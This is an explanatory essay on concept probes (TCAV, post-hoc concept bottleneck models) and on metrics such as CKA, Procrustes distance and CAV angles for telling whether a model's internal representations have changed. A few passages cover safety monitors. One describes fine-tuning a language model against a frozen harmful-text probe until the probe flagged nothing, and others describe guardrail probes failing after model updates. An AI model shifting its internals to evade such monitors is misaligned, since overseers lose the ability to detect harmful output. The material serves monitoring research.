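# Do concept probes and explanation methods change the models they explain?

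## What a concept probe is and what it could change

A concept probe is a small, usually linear classifier that researchers train to predict a human-named concept, such as "striped" or "toxic", from the numbers inside a neural network. Probes are a common form of concept-based explanation, the attempt to describe a network's inner workings in words people already use. For instance, a dermatologist may want to know whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on irregular streaks, even though nobody labelled its training images for streaks.

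In the simplest case, training a concept probe does not change the network it is used to explain. It is reasonable to ask whether it would, since the probe is trained after the network, often on quite different data. But several methods called explanations do change something, and what they change varies by method.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by a table of numbers (the weights), adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the new list on. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixels and the last holds one score for each class, such as "zebra" or "cab".

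The lists that the layers produce are called activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until somebody trains or edits the network again, whereas the activations are computed anew for each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output. A layer's representation is the pattern of its activations over many inputs.

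We can split the network at some layer into two functions, f for everything up to the split and g for everything after it. An input x then has activations f(x) at the split, and the network computes g(f(x)).

A probe takes a layer's activations, f(x), as input. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They fitted separate linear classifiers to several layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to predict the same classes as the network. The error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. They also blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network, so training the probes did not change it.

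### From photographs of stripes to a score

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used probes to explain what a network's predictions depend on. Their running example is how much stripes contribute to a network's recognition of zebras.

The analyst collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Neither set has to be large or come from the network's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, records the activations f(x) for each picture, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, with the striped examples mostly on one side. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to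 this boundary that points to the striped side. It is written v and scaled to length 1.

This yields a direction but nothing yet about zebras. For that the analyst takes a photograph of a zebra and works out how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance ε along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [g(f(x) + εv) − g(f(x))] / ε = ∇g(f(x)) · v

Here g is the zebra score alone, and ∇g is its gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each activation. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, v is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1). Then S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score ignores the size of S, so it measures how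 often a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score, but not by how much.

The method calculates the gradient from the network's existing weights, without changing any activations. One of Kim and colleagues' design goals was that the method should need no retraining or modification of the network.

Any two sets of photographs give a CAV, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, another image network, this test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

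### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

TCAV leaves the network's own classifier in place. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model replaces it.

If the cut is just before the final classification step, f is nearly the whole network and g is only its last stage. Freezing f means holding fixed its weights and any stored statistics, such as the running averages that some layers keep from training. With f frozen, a concept layer π and a new classifier h can replace g. The concept layer turns the activations into a short list of concept scores, and h receives only those scores. The network then computes h(π(f(x))) instead of g(f(x)).

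Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built π out of CAVs. For each concept they trained a linear classifier on 50 pairs of images, and they scored a new image by projecting its activations onto the resulting vector c, that is, by computing ⟨f(x), c⟩/‖c‖². For h they chose a sparse linear model, which gives most concepts zero weight, so that a person can read off that the class "rose" draws on "flower", "thorns" and "red". (Their paper uses the letter g for this new classifier, which can confuse anyone who compares sources.)

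h is trained to predict the correct labels, not to agree with g, so the two can differ considerably. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original classifier reached an accuracy of 0.701 and the concept version 0.520, so they must give different answers on at least 18 images in every 100. The original g in this case was itself a new linear classifier that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had fitted on top of a general-purpose image encoder. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, the scores were close. The original scored 0.963 and the concept version 0.947 with only eight concepts, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of malignant from benign lesions. Even with scores this close, the two classifiers could err on different lesions.

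Yuksekgonul and colleagues also propose a hybrid that adds a correction computed directly from f(x). This raises CIFAR-100 accuracy to 0.680, but the correction bypasses the concepts, so the concept scores no longer account for the whole prediction.

### Four things that "changing the model" can mean

Sometimes the weights themselves change. For example, a spam filter that keeps learning whenever its user marks a message will sort some messages differently next month. Researchers can also make more targeted changes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

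Sometimes researchers study a changed copy of a model instead of the original. Suppose a bank wants to know how its loan model uses postcodes, so it deletes the postcode column, trains the model again from scratch and studies the result. Its direct findings are about the new model. Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights, also produces such a copy.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained probes for two concepts, one of them "snakes", on image networks with frozen weights. They then removed up to 10,000 of the training images that mattered most for a concept, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The new probes detected the concepts about as accurately as the old ones. This is evidence about how training gives rise to concepts, but it does not establish that the retrained networks compute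 the same thing as the originals. The changes to the networks came from the retraining, not the probes.

The difference between altering a model and replacing it with a copy is whether anyone kept the old file. This matters quite a lot for explanations, because anyone with the old file can check the copy against the original.

An intervention changes a model's activations during a run but not its weights. For example, the operator of a customer-service chatbot might add a "politeness" vector to one layer while the model composes a reply. The next conversation, without the vector, runs on the unchanged model. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, an unfinished sentence stating that a named person "was born in 19", and replaced one component of the activations with its value for another person. If that component carries the birth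 year, replacing its value for someone born in the 1920s with the value for someone born in the 1980s should shift the predicted decade towards the 1980s.

Finally, the explanation can change while the model stays the same. For example, two consultants could examine the same photo-sorting program, one with holiday snapshots and the other with pictures from a furniture catalogue, and produce different reports. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different probe datasets led to very different explanations. Someone who saw only the two reports might well conclude that somebody had changed the program.

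TCAV examines a model without changing it. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model changes only part of the model it explains, since it keeps the backbone f but replaces the step from f(x) to the prediction.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Studies of probes often report only one figure, the probe's accuracy on examples it did not train on. That figure does not prove that the probe detects the concept it is named after or that the model uses the concept, though readers tend to assume both. Either claim has little to do with whether the model has been changed.

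#### Does the probe detect the named concept?

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) call this property concept alignment and test it with probes built to lack it. For a concept such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then gathered horse-free images that the probe wrongly classed as horses, and trained a second probe with these in place of the horse images. Over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes, which had never had an example of the concept, averaged 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The two probes for each concept also had similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting.

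Some of that likeness comes from the design, because the ordinary probe had learned from real horses and picked the images its counterpart learned from. The 74% is harder to attribute to the design. The counterpart got most of the way to the standard score by learning only from features of pictures without horses, so accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned. The experiment covered only one layer of one network, and the exact figures may well differ elsewhere.

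TCAV's repeated fitting offers limited protection against this. If most of the striped photographs show fabric, TCAV will find a stable direction for "fabric" across all 500 runs. Kim and colleagues found this sort of association when they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO" and the top three showed pinstripes.

Bottleneck models have the same weakness, more severely. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) consider a random concept layer, π(a) = σ(Pa), where a is the activations, P is a random matrix and σ is any invertible function. Suppose the activations occupy only an m-dimensional flat subspace of the layer, there are at least m random "concepts", and g is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities. Then a suitable h can invert σ, solve for a and apply the original g, so the output matches the original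 exactly even though the concept scores are meaningless. Real activations need not lie in a flat subspace, and a sparse h could not always reconstruct them, but Schmalwasser and colleagues report that random concept layers also reach competitive accuracy in practice. They call a concept layer "faithful" if its scores match the true concept labels on the task's own data. Faithfulness more often means how well an explanation describes what the model computes, and the random layer shows that these two meanings can differ greatly.

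#### Does the model use what the probe detects?

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, identifies the disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation. Researchers train the two separately, and the probe's performance does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the property being probed. The review cites Ravichander and colleagues, who built training sets in which a linguistic property took the same value in every example. Learning such a property would not help a model with its task, yet probes could still predict it from the model's activations.

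Emneby and colleagues show how this can happen. In ordinary least-squares regression, a probe's weight on a principal direction of the activations is cov/σ², the covariance of that direction with the target divided by the direction's variance. Where the activations hardly vary, σ² is tiny, so even a slight accidental covariance produces a very large weight. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights, which changes the formula to cov/(σ² + λ/n) for n examples and keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n.

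In the birth-year experiment, which used 8,000 prompts, the unpenalised probe had a much smaller prediction error than the ridge probe (0.067 against 0.251). But when Emneby and colleagues swapped activations along the unpenalised probe's direction, the mean squared error between the model's answer and the intended decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the ridge direction reduced it to 7.1. They chose λ because it did well on this test, and they fitted and evaluated on the same prompts, so 7.1 may make the ridge probe look better than it is. The choice of λ does not affect the unpenalised probe's result.

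TCAV partly measures whether a model uses a concept, because the gradient runs through the model's own later layers. Kim and colleagues tested it on networks they had trained on pictures with captions written into them, some of them wrong. Accuracy on caption-free pictures gave a rough measure of how much each network relied on the image, and the TCAV scores tracked that accuracy for both classes they report, cabs and cucumbers. But the gradient measures sensitivity to v, so if v stands for fabric, a high score shows that the model is sensitive to fabric.

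#### Is the model examined still the original?

If the model is frozen, comparing its weights before and after probing shows whether it changed. A retrained or fine-tuned copy will have different weights, so one has to compare its outputs with the original's on the same inputs, or measure how similar the two models' activations are.

Leaving a model unchanged doesn't ensure that a probe's concept scores are accurate or that the model's predictions depend on them. The misaligned probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues read a ResNet-50 whose weights had not been changed. Conversely, a researcher could fine-tune a copy of a model until its concept scores are accurate and its predictions depend on them. The researcher may then have a correct explanation of the copy but no explanation of the original model, which is still in use.

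## How to measure whether a model's internal representations have changed

Anyone who has kept the original model can measure how much a copy differs from it. The simplest method compares the two files and detects any change. Other methods compare the outputs, the activations of a whole layer, or the position of a single concept. These methods can give very different results, so it helps to know what each can detect.

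### Weights and stored statistics

The quickest check is to compare every number in the two files. This should cover stored statistics as well as weights, because the statistics can change while the weights stay the same. If every number matches, the two models compute the same function and there is nothing left to measure, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. (For interventions, the question is instead how far the altered activations lie from the natural distribution, the range the model produces on ordinary inputs.)

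If a model's weights differ before and after, you can't tell much from the difference about how much the model has changed. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, changes many of the stored numbers but leaves the model's output the same for every input.

The number of altered weights is also a poor guide to whether representations have changed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes trained on a language model mostly kept working after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits and so alters nearly all of them. The probes often became unreliable after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights.

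### Output agreement and KL divergence

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same top answer. It is a stricter test than equal accuracy, because two models that are each right on 90% of inputs could still disagree on up to 20%.

Agreement ignores everything except the top answer. Suppose the original model gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "zebra" and 0.1 for "horse", and the new model gives it 0.6 and 0.4. Both answer "zebra", so they agree, though the new model is much less sure. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks this up. With p for the original's probabilities and q for the new model's, it is

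KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Researchers usually average it over many inputs.

Models with similar outputs can still differ internally. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, retrained chest X-ray classifiers with a method that adds noise during training to protect patients' privacy. In almost all cases the retrained networks were about as accurate as the originals. Manna and Sett then took images on which both networks gave the same diagnosis and compared heat maps of the pixels that mattered. The average rank correlation between old and new maps never exceeded 0.32. Their agreement figures are harder to interpret, because they report agreement above 0.5 in only about 70% of cases, but two networks that are each right on 93% of images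 must agree on at least 86%.

### CKA and Procrustes distance

To compare the internals directly, one can run the same inputs through both models and record the activations at the same layer. Let X hold the original's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let Y hold the new model's. Subtract each column's average, so that every column is centred on zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 and that *System identification of neural systems* (2023) writes in this form, is then

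CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. More intuitively, CKA compares two tables, one for each model, that list how similar every pair of inputs is, measured by the dot product of their activations. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these tables after centring. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the inputs in the same pattern, up to overall scale, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

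A small example shows how much CKA can miss. A layer has two neurons and receives four inputs. The first neuron carries a dominant feature, with activations 10, 10, −10 and −10. The second carries the concept, which is present only in inputs 1 and 3, with activations 1, −1, 1 and −1. XᵀX then has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its norm is √(400² + 4²) ≈ 400.02.

Now delete the concept column. Y is left with the dominant feature only, so YᵀY is 400 and YᵀX is (400, 0). This gives

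CKA = 400² / (400.02 × 400) ≈ 0.99995

Inputs 1 and 2 now have identical activations, as do inputs 3 and 4. No probe of any kind could recover the concept from this layer, but the CKA score is almost 1.

The next change restores the concept and rotates the activations by 90°, so that each pair (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Rotation preserves every dot product between inputs, so CKA is exactly 1. The old probe checks whether the second neuron is positive, but that neuron now carries the dominant feature. The probe therefore assigns the concept to inputs 1 and 2 and gets two of the four right, no better than guessing. A fresh probe would find the concept in the first neuron and get all four right.

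CKA is 1 whether or not the rotation changes the model's outputs. The outputs stay the same if the next layer's weights have rotated to match, but they could be badly wrong if the weights haven't.

Procrustes distance is an older alternative. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over, that is, the minimum of ‖XR − Y‖² over all rotations R (reflections included). If both matrices first have their norms scaled to 1, the result lies between 0 and 2. The two matrices need the same number of columns, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out, which is no obstacle for a model and its fine-tuned copy. (In the example, we can fill the deleted column with zeros.)

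The deleted concept accounts for about 1% of the layer's variance. Deleting it gives a squared Procrustes distance of about 0.0099 but leaves CKA only 0.00005 below 1. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while a close relative of Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself. The distance is still small here, and Procrustes distance is by design zero for any rotation.

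### Known weaknesses of CKA

The deleted concept is an artificial case, but something similar happens in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components (the separate directions in which its activations vary), starting with the smallest. The detection threshold for each measure was the distance it gave between two networks that differ only in their random starting point. CKA did not pass its threshold until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of a sentence had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed its threshold when about 85% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 70%.

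By contrast, changes to the largest components can lower CKA sharply. In a simulation in *Geometric Stability* (2026), deleting only the top component reduced CKA to 0.273. So if the largest component carries something unimportant, such as the brightness of a photograph, CKA may indicate a drastic change when there is hardly any.

CKA can also fall to nearly zero when the model's function has not changed. In the four-input example, multiplying the concept neuron's activations by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights on that neuron by 100 leaves the model's function the same, but CKA drops to 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

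Not everyone would consider this a fault. Batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks, rescales neurons in a similar way and alters a network's behaviour, so *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a similarity measure should ignore such changes. I think this depends on the purpose, since rescaling matters to someone who wants to reuse an old probe but may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the model computes.

 

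The CKA score also depends on the estimator. The usual one inflates the score when there are few inputs, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, and an unbiased version corrects this. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) reports different values from several variants of CKA on the same data. Manna and Sett cite a finding by Cui and colleagues that even two random networks can score high, because inputs that are similar to begin with stay similar in both. Manna and Sett used a corrected version that removes this effect. In one of their networks, EfficientNet-V2, the corrected score between the original and its most accurate private counterpart fell from 0.94 in the earliest layers to 0.44 in the last.

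 That counterpart was the one with the least noise added in training.

A single CKA value is therefore hard to interpret. In *Pretrained Event Classification Model for High Energy Physics Analysis*, Ho, Roberts and colleagues (2026) built a reference scale by adding noise to a table of random numbers. On that scale, values above about 0.8 indicate highly similar representations, and the layer with the deleted concept would score well above that.

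Every measure based on activations depends on the choice of inputs. If none of the test photographs contains stripes, a model could lose the concept "striped" entirely without any effect on CKA, Procrustes distance or agreement.

### The angle between old and new CAVs

CKA and Procrustes distance compare whole layers. To track a single concept, one can fit a CAV on the original model and another on the changed model, using the same examples, and measure the angle θ between the two vectors. If both vectors have length 1, then cos θ = v_old · v_new.

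The angle is meaningful only if the neurons of the two models correspond. They do for the same layer of a model and its fine-tuned copy. A network trained from scratch with other random starting weights will put its features in different neurons, so one would expect a large angle even if it had learned the same things. Comparing different layers is misleading too. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a 2026 paper on language models, 

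compares a concept's direction before and after the layers in which the concept takes shape. Over 493 combinations of concept and model, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.285, or about 73°, and each of those comparisons lies within one unchanged model.

Some of the angle can also come from how the CAVs are fitted. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compares CAVs from several kinds of classifier with pattern CAVs, an alternative method, in cases where the concept's true direction is known. The pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction, although the classifiers separated the examples better. It therefore makes sense to fit both CAVs by the same method, and to check how far the unchanged model's CAV moves when it is fitted to a different sample of examples.

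*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives a rule for how much an old probe weakens when a concept's direction rotates. If the examples with and without the concept form two equal, round clouds, an old probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, rotated the direction for unsafe prompts by 30.5° to 35.1°. By the rule, the old probe should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, but it kept more.

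Real activations may not form round clouds, in which case a much smaller rotation can ruin a probe. In the four-input example, a rotation by θ turns the second neuron's activation into a sin θ + b cos θ, where a is ±10 and b is ±1. The dominant feature outweighs the concept once 10 sin θ exceeds cos θ, which happens at 5.7°. The rule would predict a loss of 0.5% at that angle, but the old probe's accuracy falls to chance.

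The angle also doesn't detect a uniform shift. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3 to the concept neuron's activation for every input, so that the activations become 4, 2, 4 and 2. The concept's direction stays the same, and CKA and Procrustes distance miss the shift because they centre the activations first. But the old probe now assigns the concept to every input, because all four activations are positive.

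In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model against a frozen probe for harmful text. The activations for harmful text shifted across the probe's boundary until the probe no longer flagged any of it. Harmful and harmless text remained separable, so a new probe could have told them apart.

### The old probe against a fresh one

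The most direct test for a single concept is to run the old probe on the new model and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the new model, using the same held-out examples for both. If only the new probe succeeds, the model still represents the concept, but differently. If both fail, the model no longer represents the concept in a form that such probes can use.

The table applies this test to the four-input layer, alongside the other measures.

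| Change to the layer | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Angle between CAVs | Old probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept deleted | 0.99995 | 0.01 | no new CAV | 50% | 50% |
| Rotation by 90° | 1 | 0 | 90° | 50% | 100% |
| 3 added to the concept neuron | 1 | 0 | 0° | 50% | 100% |
| Concept neuron multiplied by 100 | 0.02 | 1.60 | 0° | 100% | 100% |

Only the two probes together distinguish the lost concept from the ones that moved. To tell a shift from a rotation, one can keep the old probe's direction and adjust only its threshold, which repairs the probe after a shift but not after a 90° rotation. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that flag dangerous prompts and finds that resetting the threshold using harmless prompts returns the false alarm rate to its target.

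Concepts seem to move more often than they disappear. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* concludes that when an old probe fails after an update, the signal it was trained to detect is usually still present.

That conclusion needs care, because a fresh probe can succeed for the wrong reason, as the misaligned probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did. Suppose fine-tuning removes the concept "horse" from a model but leaves "grass" and "fence". A fresh "horse" probe may still do well on ordinary photographs by relying on grass and fences, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept had moved rather than disappeared. A test set that includes horses indoors and empty paddocks would expose the mistake.

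The fresh probe can also fail when the model still represents the concept. The concept might have moved to another layer, or the model might now represent it in a way that no linear probe can use. For example, in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two features, each either +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and used probes to predict whether the two were equal. Linear probes scored 50%, while probes that could also multiply activations together scored 100%.

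### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Lee and Kondor also offer a theory of what should happen to a probe when a model changes. Let h(x) be the original model's activations just before its final step, and let Λ be the weight matrix that turns them into output scores Λh(x). A second model has h′(x) and Λ′. Suppose both models give the same scores for every input, so Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x). Suppose also that both layers have d neurons, both matrices have rank d, and the original model's activations span all d dimensions.

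Because Λ′ has rank d, we can solve the equation for h′(x), which gives h′(x) = Bh(x) for a fixed matrix B. Lee and Kondor prove that B is unique and invertible. If the final step adds a constant to each score, h′(x) may also contain a constant shift.

So two models with identical outputs can differ in their last layer only by an invertible linear map and a shift. The map can be a rotation, but it can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so CKA may be low for two models that behave identically. An old probe that computes w · h(x) will usually fail if its weights w are applied to h′(x). But since h(x) = B⁻¹h′(x), the probe w · B⁻¹h′(x) gives every input the same score as before. In the rotated example, this converted probe uses the first neuron with its sign reversed and gets all four inputs right.

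The theorem covers only the last layer, and a fine-tuned copy rarely has exactly the same outputs as its original. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version, in which similar outputs imply roughly matching activations, but the error can be large if Λ barely responds to some directions. They say the middle layers, where researchers often place probes, may behave differently.

To test how a concept's representation has changed, a researcher can run unlabelled inputs through the old and new models, estimate the map between their activations, and use it to apply the old probe to the new model. If the mapped probe works, the concept's representation has changed along with the rest of the layer. If it fails but a probe trained on the new model works, the model may have changed how it represents this concept in particular.

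Lee and Kondor tried this between two unrelated language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A sentiment probe scored 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral. A probe for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

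For these transfers, Lee and Kondor used only the directions that at least one probe in their collection depends on, which they call the probe-visible quotient. This restricted method scored 0.677 on Mistral for privacy violations, a concept outside the collection, while a map between the full sets of activations scored 0.929. They regard the lower score as an advantage, because users can tell from it that the collection does not cover the concept. But the full map seems more informative for measuring whether a concept has survived, because the probe transferred with it did work.

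### Comparing two networks concept by concept

A probe can only test for concepts chosen in advance. Other methods look for whatever concepts each network has and then match them across networks. In an early example, *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) groups words by their activations, once in a language model and once in its fine-tuned copy, and counts two groups as the same concept if they share enough words.

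Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (ICLR 2025), developed a method for comparing the concepts in two image networks. They cut images of one class into patches, run the patches through the first network, and break its activations down into ten recurring patterns, which they treat as concepts. Each patch gets a coefficient for each concept that measures how strongly the concept is present. They then fit a sparse linear regression that predicts these coefficients from the second network's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual coefficients is the similarity score for that concept. A score near 1 means the second network has the concept too, and a score near 0 means it doesn't, at least in linear form.

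One test of the method compared two networks trained to recognise birds from modified photographs. For the first network, a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, so it helped to identify that species. For the second, the square appeared on half of all pictures regardless of species, so it did not help identify any of them. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The first network had a concept that responded to the pink square. The second network's score for that concept was about zero, but its scores for two other concepts were high. A single CKA value could not have shown which concept differed.

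Kondapaneni and colleagues also checked whether such differences affect a network's answers. They replaced one concept's coefficients with the second network's predictions, rebuilt the activations, and measured the KL divergence and the share of unchanged answers. A poor match changed the output only if the concept was important to the network's decision. The method requires somebody to look at the patches and decide what each concept is, and ten concepts never reproduce the activations exactly.

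For language models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the raw activations stayed above 0.96, but the similarity between the lists of features fell as low as 0.557. Some of this drop may come from the autoencoder, because it was trained before the fine-tuning and a small change in activations can switch a feature on or off. Even so, raw activations can stay very similar while the features people use for explanations change.

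### Controls for an experiment with modified data

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an image network on photographs with the stripes edited out, and the accuracy of the old "striped" probe falls from 90% to 71%. It would be tempting to blame the editing for all 19 points. But some of the drop could be noise in the measurement, some could be luck in the training, and some could come from the extra training itself, whatever the photographs showed. Three controls can separate these:

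- **An untouched copy.** The researcher puts an identical copy of the original through the same measurements, with new samples of test images and newly fitted probes. Any difference from the original must be measurement noise.
- **Other random seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the images. Repeating the training with several seeds gives the spread that is due to luck.
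- **Equal training on unmodified data.** Another copy gets the same photographs with their stripes intact, for the same number of steps and with the same settings. Any change in this copy comes from further training, not from the edits.

Suppose the old probe's accuracy stays within a point of 90% on the untouched copy. It averages 84% on copies trained with the stripes intact, ranging from 82% to 86% across seeds, and 71% on copies trained without stripes, ranging from 69% to 73%. Of the 19-point drop on the copies trained without stripes, 6 points are due to further training and 13 to the modified data. The 13-point difference is well outside the spread between seeds.

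This subtraction works for accuracies but not for angles or CKA. Two 30° rotations at right angles to each other move a direction by about 41°, not 60°. For such measures, a better method is to compare the copies trained on modified data directly with those trained on unmodified data. The distance between them should be clearly larger than the distance between two copies trained on the same data with different seeds.

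If the researcher retrains the model from scratch instead of fine-tuning it, the control is a network also retrained from scratch, but on the original data. The neurons of the two networks don't correspond, so the researcher can't use the CAV angle or the old probe without first estimating a map between the networks. Fresh probes, output agreement and CKA still work without this map.

This design comes from reasoning rather than an established protocol, though parts of it have precedents. Ding and colleagues used the distance between networks trained from different seeds as their detection threshold. Ho and colleagues trained five classifiers of particle collisions for each condition and compared pretrained, fine-tuned and newly trained networks. This helps to separate the effect of the starting point from that of fine-tuning, but they did not include a pretrained network given only more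 of its original training. In the pink-square experiment, both networks learned from modified photographs, so comparing them shows how they differ from each other but not how either differs from a network trained without pink squares.

Testing a few concepts that the modification should not affect is also useful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* includes such controls, which showed that the rotation was not specific to the direction for unsafe prompts. If a probe for "wooden" loses as much accuracy as the probe for "striped", the edited photographs have probably disturbed the layer in general, and the researcher has no evidence of an effect specific to stripes.

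## Training a probe on modified data while the model stays frozen

Researchers often have to take a probe's concept examples from outside the model's training data. They may use pictures of stripes from a texture catalogue, photos of horses with the background removed, or labels supplied by a second model. If the explained model is frozen, these choices change the probe but not the model's weights. The probe sometimes changes so much that it fails to detect its concept in the images the model has to classify.

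### Why the weights stay the same

Let a = f(x) be the activations for one example, and let c be its label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A common kind of linear probe computes p = σ(w · a + b), where w is the probe's list of weights, b sets its threshold, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Training compares p with c and corrects the probe a little after each example:

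w ← w − η(p − c)a

Here η is a small step size, and b changes by a similar rule. Suppose the activations are (2, 1), the label is 1, η is 0.1, and w and b start at zero. Then p is 0.5, and w moves to (0.1, 0.05). The rule treats the activations as fixed numbers and doesn't change the model weights that produced them.

One could run every example through the model once, save the activations in a table, delete the model and still train the same probe from the table. Training the probe therefore leaves the model unchanged, whether the examples are ordinary photographs, edited ones, mislabelled ones or pure noise.

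But the model stays frozen only if the researcher sets up the training that way. The probe's error depends on the model's weights, because they determine *a*, and standard software calculates that dependence unless the researcher turns this off. If the researcher also lets the training routine adjust the model's weights, the model changes along with the probe, and the result is a fine-tuned model. Alain and Bengio blocked the training signal from reaching the model to prevent this.

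### The exception: batch normalisation

Blocking the signal protects the weights but not every stored number. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each neuron by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, the layer takes these from the current batch of inputs and also updates a running average of each. In evaluation mode, it uses the running averages and leaves them alone. The update is

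new average = (1 − m) × old average + m × batch average

where m is called the momentum. (Some software libraries use the word for 1 − m instead.) In PyTorch, a widely used library, m is 0.1 by default. Each batch therefore keeps 90% of the old average, and ten batches keep 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A hundred concept images in batches of ten are enough for that. If the researcher passes the same images through the model twenty times, practically nothing of the old average remains.

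The update doesn't use the probe's error, so switching off the training signal doesn't stop it. The model can keep all its original weights and still behave differently. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on the model's usual photographs and 5 on the probe's pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. After ten batches the stored mean is 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 5 = 3.95. For a photograph that gives this neuron a value of 3, the layer used to output 1. It now outputs −0.95, which becomes 0 if the next step sets negative values to zero.

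Putting the model in evaluation mode before recording activations avoids the problem. Comparing the stored averages before and after recording shows whether someone forgot to do this. Restoring the old averages repairs the model but not the probe. In training mode, a picture's activations depend on the other pictures in its batch, so the probe has learned from activations that the model doesn't produce in normal use.

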